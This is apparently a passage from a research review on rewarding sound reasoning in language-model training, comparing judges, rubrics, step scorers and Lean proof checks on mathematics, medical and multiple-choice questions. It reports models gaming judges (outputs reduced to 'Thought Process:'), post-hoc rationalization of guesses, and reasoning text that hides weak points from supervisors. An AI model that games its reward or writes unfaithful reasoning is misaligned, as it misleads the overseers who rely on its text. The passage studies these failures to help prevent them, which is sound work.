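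A model can also choose an answer first and then write an argument for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that this is efficient for a confident model, which gains little from deriving the answer again and may discount reasoning that contradicts it. But if the model guessed, the reader gets a persuasive argument for a guess. A consistency reward may encourage models to work this way, because arguing for an option already chosen is an easy way to make the text and the answer agree.

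Not all written reasoning is of this kind. *The Last Word Often Wins* stopped models partway through their reasoning and found that the answer was rarely available early and emerged step by step. But the text alone may not show which kind it is. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) gave models hints towards an option and tried to detect when the hint had decided the answer. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did better than a monitor that used its written reasoning, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. CIR can show that a model settled on its answer early, but not whether it guessed the answer or recalled it immediately.

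Finally, reasoning can be consistent with the answer and still be wrong. In one example from *CORA*, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The original model wrote that the cone looks smaller and concluded that the trailer is closer, but then correctly answered "traffic cone". After consistency training, it wrote nearly the same observations but concluded that the cone's "size and position" suggest it is closer. The reasoning no longer contradicts the answer, but the cone's smaller size is still not evidence that it is closer.

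Rewarding consistency can also favour wrong answers that follow from the reasoning. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, inconsistency fell from 7.4% to about 6%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%. The share of responses that were consistent but wrong rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

The same thing can happen with a right answer. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples of more detailed reasoning after training, the model calculates the area enclosed by $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model misses the square's left corner, describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The shape is wrong, but the answer is right and follows from the text, so a consistency check would pass it.

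## Checking that the reasoning is sound

A checker can reject the solution with the imaginary triangle only if it detects that the region is not a triangle. Researchers have tried four kinds of checker: a judge model that marks the reasoning right or wrong, a grading rubric for each question, a model that scores every step, and a program that verifies formal proofs.

### What an imperfect judge does to the reward

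Take again a model that reasons soundly in 20 of 100 rollouts on four-option questions and guesses blindly in the other 80. The answer check rewards 40 rollouts. A judge then reads those 40 and withdraws the reward wherever it finds a flaw. Suppose it catches 80% of the flawed rollouts and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones:

| Reward | Sound rollouts rewarded | Lucky rollouts rewarded | Lucky share |
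|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Answer check and judge | 18 | 4 | 18% |

The gap $\alpha - \beta$, which sets the strength of the training signal, rises from 0.75 to 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

However, the check also rejects two sound rollouts, which GRPO then treats like wrong answers, making their reasoning less probable. Rewards also become rarer. If every question were like this one, 14% of groups of eight would contain no reward, up from 2%. But rarer rewards are what a trainer wants on questions that the model can only guess, where the share of groups that produce an update falls from 90% to 34%.

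A judge with a fixed error rate is most useful early in training or on hard questions, when sound reasoning is rare. When 5% of rollouts use sound reasoning, the judge described above cuts the share of rewards that go to lucky guesses from 83% to 51%. At 90%, that share is below 3% even without the judge, which would reject nine sound rollouts for every two lucky ones.

### Marking right answers as flawed

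Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, examined right answers to mathematics problems from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained one of the models with ordinary RLVR, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed near 30%. Their remedy gives such answers a reward between those for right and wrong ones:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, no flaw found} \\ 0 & \text{right answer, flaw found} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

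With a perfect judge, FAPO's average reward for a group is the share of sound rollouts minus the share of wrong answers. A flawed right answer earns 0, so its advantage is positive while wrong answers outnumber sound rollouts and negative once sound rollouts outnumber wrong answers. Ding and colleagues intend this shift because they think flawed successes help a weak model progress. On four-option questions, if the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't reason soundly, the advantage turns negative when about 43% of its rollouts are sound. Until then, FAPO still reinforces lucky guesses, though less than plain GRPO does.

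The judge is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads the problem, the answer key and the solution in numbered paragraphs, and returns the number of the first paragraph with an error. If it only had to decide whether a solution was flawed, it could guess between two options, so Ding and colleagues also trained it with a penalty that grew with the distance between its answer and the actual error. On their test set, 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it caught 91.4% of the flawed ones. (In the worked example, 89% of the judge's rejections are correct, and it catches 80% of flawed solutions.) Before this training, the model caught 97.9%, but only 69.4% of its flags were correct. Judges without the training often objected to trivial flaws such as an unsimplified fraction.

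The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B on free-form mathematics problems, once with the ordinary reward and once with FAPO. The table compares the two runs, in per cent:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary → FAPO | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 |

Of the tests, only GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, and neither model trained on that format. This test had by far the most right answers with flawed reasoning, and the smallest relative drop in them under FAPO. People checked 20 of each model's right answers on it and found flawed reasoning in 10 after ordinary training and 7 after FAPO, but the sample is too small to confirm an improvement. The judge added less than 20% to the training time.

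### A rubric for each problem

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, study solutions that jump to the right result without deriving it. In one, a model looking for functions that satisfy an equation tries two pairs that fail, then simply writes down the correct pair and checks it for a single number. The researchers call such a jump a miracle step and distinguish it from five other flaws, such as dividing by a variable that might be zero or generalising from a few cases.

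They replaced the answer check with a graded score in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubric must suit any valid method and name specific things to look for, such as a stated reason for each step.
2. Gemini grades a varied set of solutions against the rubrics.
3. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learns to predict these grades from the problem, the rubric and the solution.
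4. During reinforcement learning, this model gives each rollout a score $s_i$ from 0 to 10, and the reward is $r_i = s_i/10$.

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 free-form mathematics problems for 200 steps, once with the ordinary reward and once with the rubric reward. They measured the share of problems on which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning, which is similar to CoT-Pass@K. On AIME 2024, this share was 26.7% with the ordinary reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 with the ordinary reward to 50 with the rubric reward, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to more detailed solutions.

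Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training examples and judged the final results, which could have biased the results towards the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts and found no such bias. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from that of learning from a much stronger model. The trained scorer also made mistakes, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

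### Scoring each step

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. It learns from labelled steps, which people are slow to produce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common substitute, in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. Multiple-choice questions would make these labels unreliable, because a continuation can reach the right answer by guessing. With four options, blind guessing would succeed 25% of the time after a useless step and 50% of the time after a step that ruled out two wrong options.

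Med-PRM, a medical process reward model, avoids this by checking steps against clinical guidelines and medical literature. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, used it to train models on medical multiple-choice questions without an answer key. In their method, PROSE, the reward is the score of the weakest step:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \min_t p_{i,t} & \text{if the program can read an answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

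Here $p_{i,t}$ is the score of step $t$ in rollout $i$. The comparison run rewarded agreement with the model's own most common answer. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy across four question sets was 63.5% before training, 67.1% after the comparison run and 74.0% after PROSE. Both runs trained the model on the test questions without the answer keys.

Using the minimum step score was essential. When Fan and colleagues used the average instead, the reward climbed almost to its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. A model can raise the average, but not the minimum, by adding easy steps.

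PROSE does not show whether a step reward improves on an answer key, because no run used an answer key. Fan and colleagues also measured only answer accuracy. Med-PRM has medical knowledge that the trained model may lack, so the model could have learned facts from Med-PRM without learning to reason more soundly.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, made the missing comparison. Their model can search medical literature before it answers. Clinicians helped to write yes/no criteria for five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. After automatic pruning, 15 criteria remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marks each step on those that apply to it, and the marks adjust the ordinary advantage slightly:

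$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{answer}} + 0.05\, A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}$$

The step advantage compares a step with others that the model took in a similar situation. Training used four medical datasets, three of them multiple choice. Adding the step marks to the answer reward raised Qwen3-4B's average score on the six multiple-choice tests from 59.5% to 62.0%, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's from 43.4% to 50.3%. When the researchers instead gave the whole response one combined mark, so that an early search step shared the credit or blame for later steps, the overall scores hardly differed from those of answer-only training.

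This is the best direct evidence that rewarding the process can help on multiple-choice questions. But the criteria mostly concern good reasoning habits, such as whether the model weighed its evidence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a response can meet these criteria and still contain a false medical claim.

### Checking a formal proof

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker whose results don't depend on how well an argument is written. Its questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises, so a blind guess is right one time in three. A language model first translates the premises and the statement into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. The model in training then writes three arguments, one for each possible answer. The arguments for "true" and "false" can include a Lean proof.

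The first of two rewards covers the whole response, and the second covers each argument separately:

$$R^{\text{response}} = \lambda_a[\text{right answer}] + \lambda_f[\text{valid layout}]$$

$$R^{\text{argument}} = \lambda_p[\text{right verdict}] + \lambda_v[\text{proof accepted}] + \lambda_c[\text{consistent}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The argument for "unknown" has no proof term. The program turns both rewards into advantages and applies the second only to the words of the argument it was computed for. A model that guesses "true" correctly but gives an invalid proof still earns the answer reward but loses the terms for the proof and for consistency.

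The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, averaged over six logic sets, was:

| Set-up | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, questions in ordinary language | 80.7 |
| Untrained, questions translated into Lean | 90.0 |
| Trained with random rewards | 91.9 |
| Trained with rewards for the answer and layout | 92.7 |
| Trained with proof-checked rewards | 93.7 |
| The same, with up to three repairs of failed proofs during the test | 96.5 |

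The proof-checked reward raised accuracy only one point above ordinary GRPO, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions, and random rewards came within a point of ordinary GRPO. Most of the total gain came from the translation and the repairs. The model did respond to the argument rewards, however. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced these rewards with "true" and "false", accuracy fell to 72.8%.

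A model can still guess "unknown" without proving anything, and failing to find a proof does not establish that none exists. Any proof is also about the translated question, which may not match the original. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that were trivially true.

### What carries over to multiple choice

PROSE, FaithMed and VeriLogic trained on questions with a fixed set of answers, while FAPO and the rubric method trained only on free-form mathematics. The reward formulas of FAPO and the rubric method would work unchanged on multiple-choice questions, but their judges' error rates would probably change. The judges learned from mathematical solutions, where a wrong step is usually easier to identify than in an argument about a drug.

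The mathematical studies also did not have to decide how a judge should treat elimination. If a model rules out every wrong treatment for the pregnant patient on good medical grounds, a judge looking for invalid steps will probably accept its reasoning. A trainer who does not want to reward this would have to tell the judge to reject arguments that depend on the list of options. A model that rules out two options and then guesses is probably easier to catch, because nothing in the text supports its final choice.

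The mathematical studies may understate how much a judge helps on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses are rarer in free-form mathematics and the judge has fewer to remove. However, a multiple-choice guess may come with a paragraph of true but irrelevant medical facts, and a judge that checks only for errors will not catch it.

### Judges that make excuses, and models that please them

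A judge that is given the right answer may fill in steps missing from the model's reasoning. FAPO's judge is given the answer key, but the untrained version was too harsh rather than too lenient, at least in mathematics. The rubric scorer and Med-PRM work without the key. A judge without the key can't use it to fill in missing steps, but a weaker judge may then accept a wrong argument because it makes the same mistake. A trainer can measure the key's effect by having the judge grade the same arguments with and without it.

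Judges also have biases that a model can learn to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the reward gained from a process reward model, so the reward model had been rewarding style. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore argues that step scores should supplement the answer check, not replace it.

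Checking the answer limits how much a model can gain by misleading the judge. In FAPO, a wrong answer earns −1 however the judge would rate the reasoning. If the judge accepts all of a model's flawed reasoning, the model gets the ordinary reward, which still rewards lucky guesses. PROSE and the rubric reward lack this limit, so a persuasive argument for the wrong option can score well. Even with the answer check, a model can still learn to add convincing but flawed reasoning to its lucky guesses.

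A judge's initial accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy later in training. In Gupta and Joshi's study of medical rubrics, a weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that a panel of stronger models considered unmet. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts, so a better judge cannot make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

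The choice of judge also matters in ordinary use. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared four judges that scored reasoning steps for training models on medical images and text. The general-purpose GPT-5-mini gave the best average results, ahead of the specialised Med-PRM.

### Intuition and fields without agreed steps

A model may recall an answer that it cannot derive. Mang and colleagues had their model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had reached correct answers with other flaws in the reasoning. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers.

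Penalising unsupported answers could teach a model to invent a derivation for something it remembers. The one-sentence reply about ketotifen eye drops contains no false step, and a reader might prefer it to a made-up argument. Whether it deserves the reward depends on the purpose of the training. An unsupported answer is of little use to supervisors who need to check it, even when it is right. A rubric could accept answers that are labelled as recall, which would at least be honest, but these studies did not try this.

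Medicine and law also lack a single agreed path from question to answer. Two good doctors may weigh the same symptoms in different orders. FaithMed sets standards for how an argument is conducted and leaves its content open, as do the method-neutral rubrics in mathematics. A legal rubric could similarly score whether a response states the relevant rule and applies it to the facts. This is only a suggestion, because none of these experiments included training on law and lawyers may disagree about which rule is relevant.

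### Pressure on the reasoning text

The most serious objection to rewarding sound reasoning is that it could make the reasoning text less useful for oversight. Once the reward depends on that text, training rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

Ding and colleagues tried rewarding a model for the share of correct steps before the first error. The model began to write only high-confidence steps. Its text contained fewer visible errors, but a supervisor could no longer have found the weak point of an argument by reading it.

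The usual reply is that answer-only training does not protect the text either, as the placeholder "reasoning process here" showed. A soundness reward at least makes the text worth reading as an argument. But these experiments measured only whether the text argues well for the answer, not whether it accurately describes how the model chose it. A trainer who relies on the text for oversight should also test whether the reasoning affects the answer, for instance by cutting the reasoning short.

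### Rewarding, filtering or auditing

The same judge can serve in several ways. In the worked example, it rejects 18 right answers, 16 lucky and 2 sound. The table shows the GRPO advantages in a large group, depending on what the trainer does with them:

| Treatment of a rejected right answer | Passed by the judge | Rejected by the judge | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1.22 | – | −0.82 |
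| Counts as wrong | 1.88 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Left out of the group | 1.65 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Earns FAPO's middle reward | 1.68 | +0.46 | −0.75 |

Counting rejected answers as wrong does the most to discourage lucky guesses, but it also penalizes the two sound rollouts. In an early trial by Ding and colleagues, this treatment improved the model more slowly than ordinary training at first but beat it in the end. If rejected answers are left out instead, the judge's mistakes waste some data but don't push the model away from good arguments. FAPO's reward is the most lenient at this stage and becomes stricter as the model improves. Many early successes on multiple-choice questions are guesses that the model can learn nothing useful from, so leaving rejected answers out seems a better starting point than rewarding them.

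Filtering still influences what the model writes, because only arguments that the judge accepts get reinforced. It also wastes information when the judge is poor. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of training without answer keys in which a checker with only 25% to 39% precision helped when its verdicts were used as weights, but hurt when they were used to select which responses to keep.

Instead of training the model, a trainer can use the judge to choose among its finished answers. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.0% when Med-PRM picked the best of 16 responses, and 74.9% when the model was trained with PROSE and its answers were put to a majority vote. For Qwen3-1.7B, selection scored higher than training, at 63.3% to 61.4%, perhaps because such a small model could not learn to produce the better arguments. Selection also requires running the judge on every future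 question, which a trained model avoids.

Auditing puts the least optimization pressure on the judge. The judge reads a sample of correct answers, and its verdicts never enter the reward. Schumann and Riezler used their judge this way. Auditing doesn't remove lucky guesses, but it gives the trainer a measure of process accuracy that the model has had no chance to game. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, an auditing agent that had no knowledge of the judge's biases flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited them.

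A trainer who rewards or filters with one judge needs a different one to audit the reasoning. But two language models may share the same blind spots. Gupta and Joshi report that the verdicts of nine leading judge models carried only about as much information as two independent votes, so people who know the subject should also check some of the audited answers.
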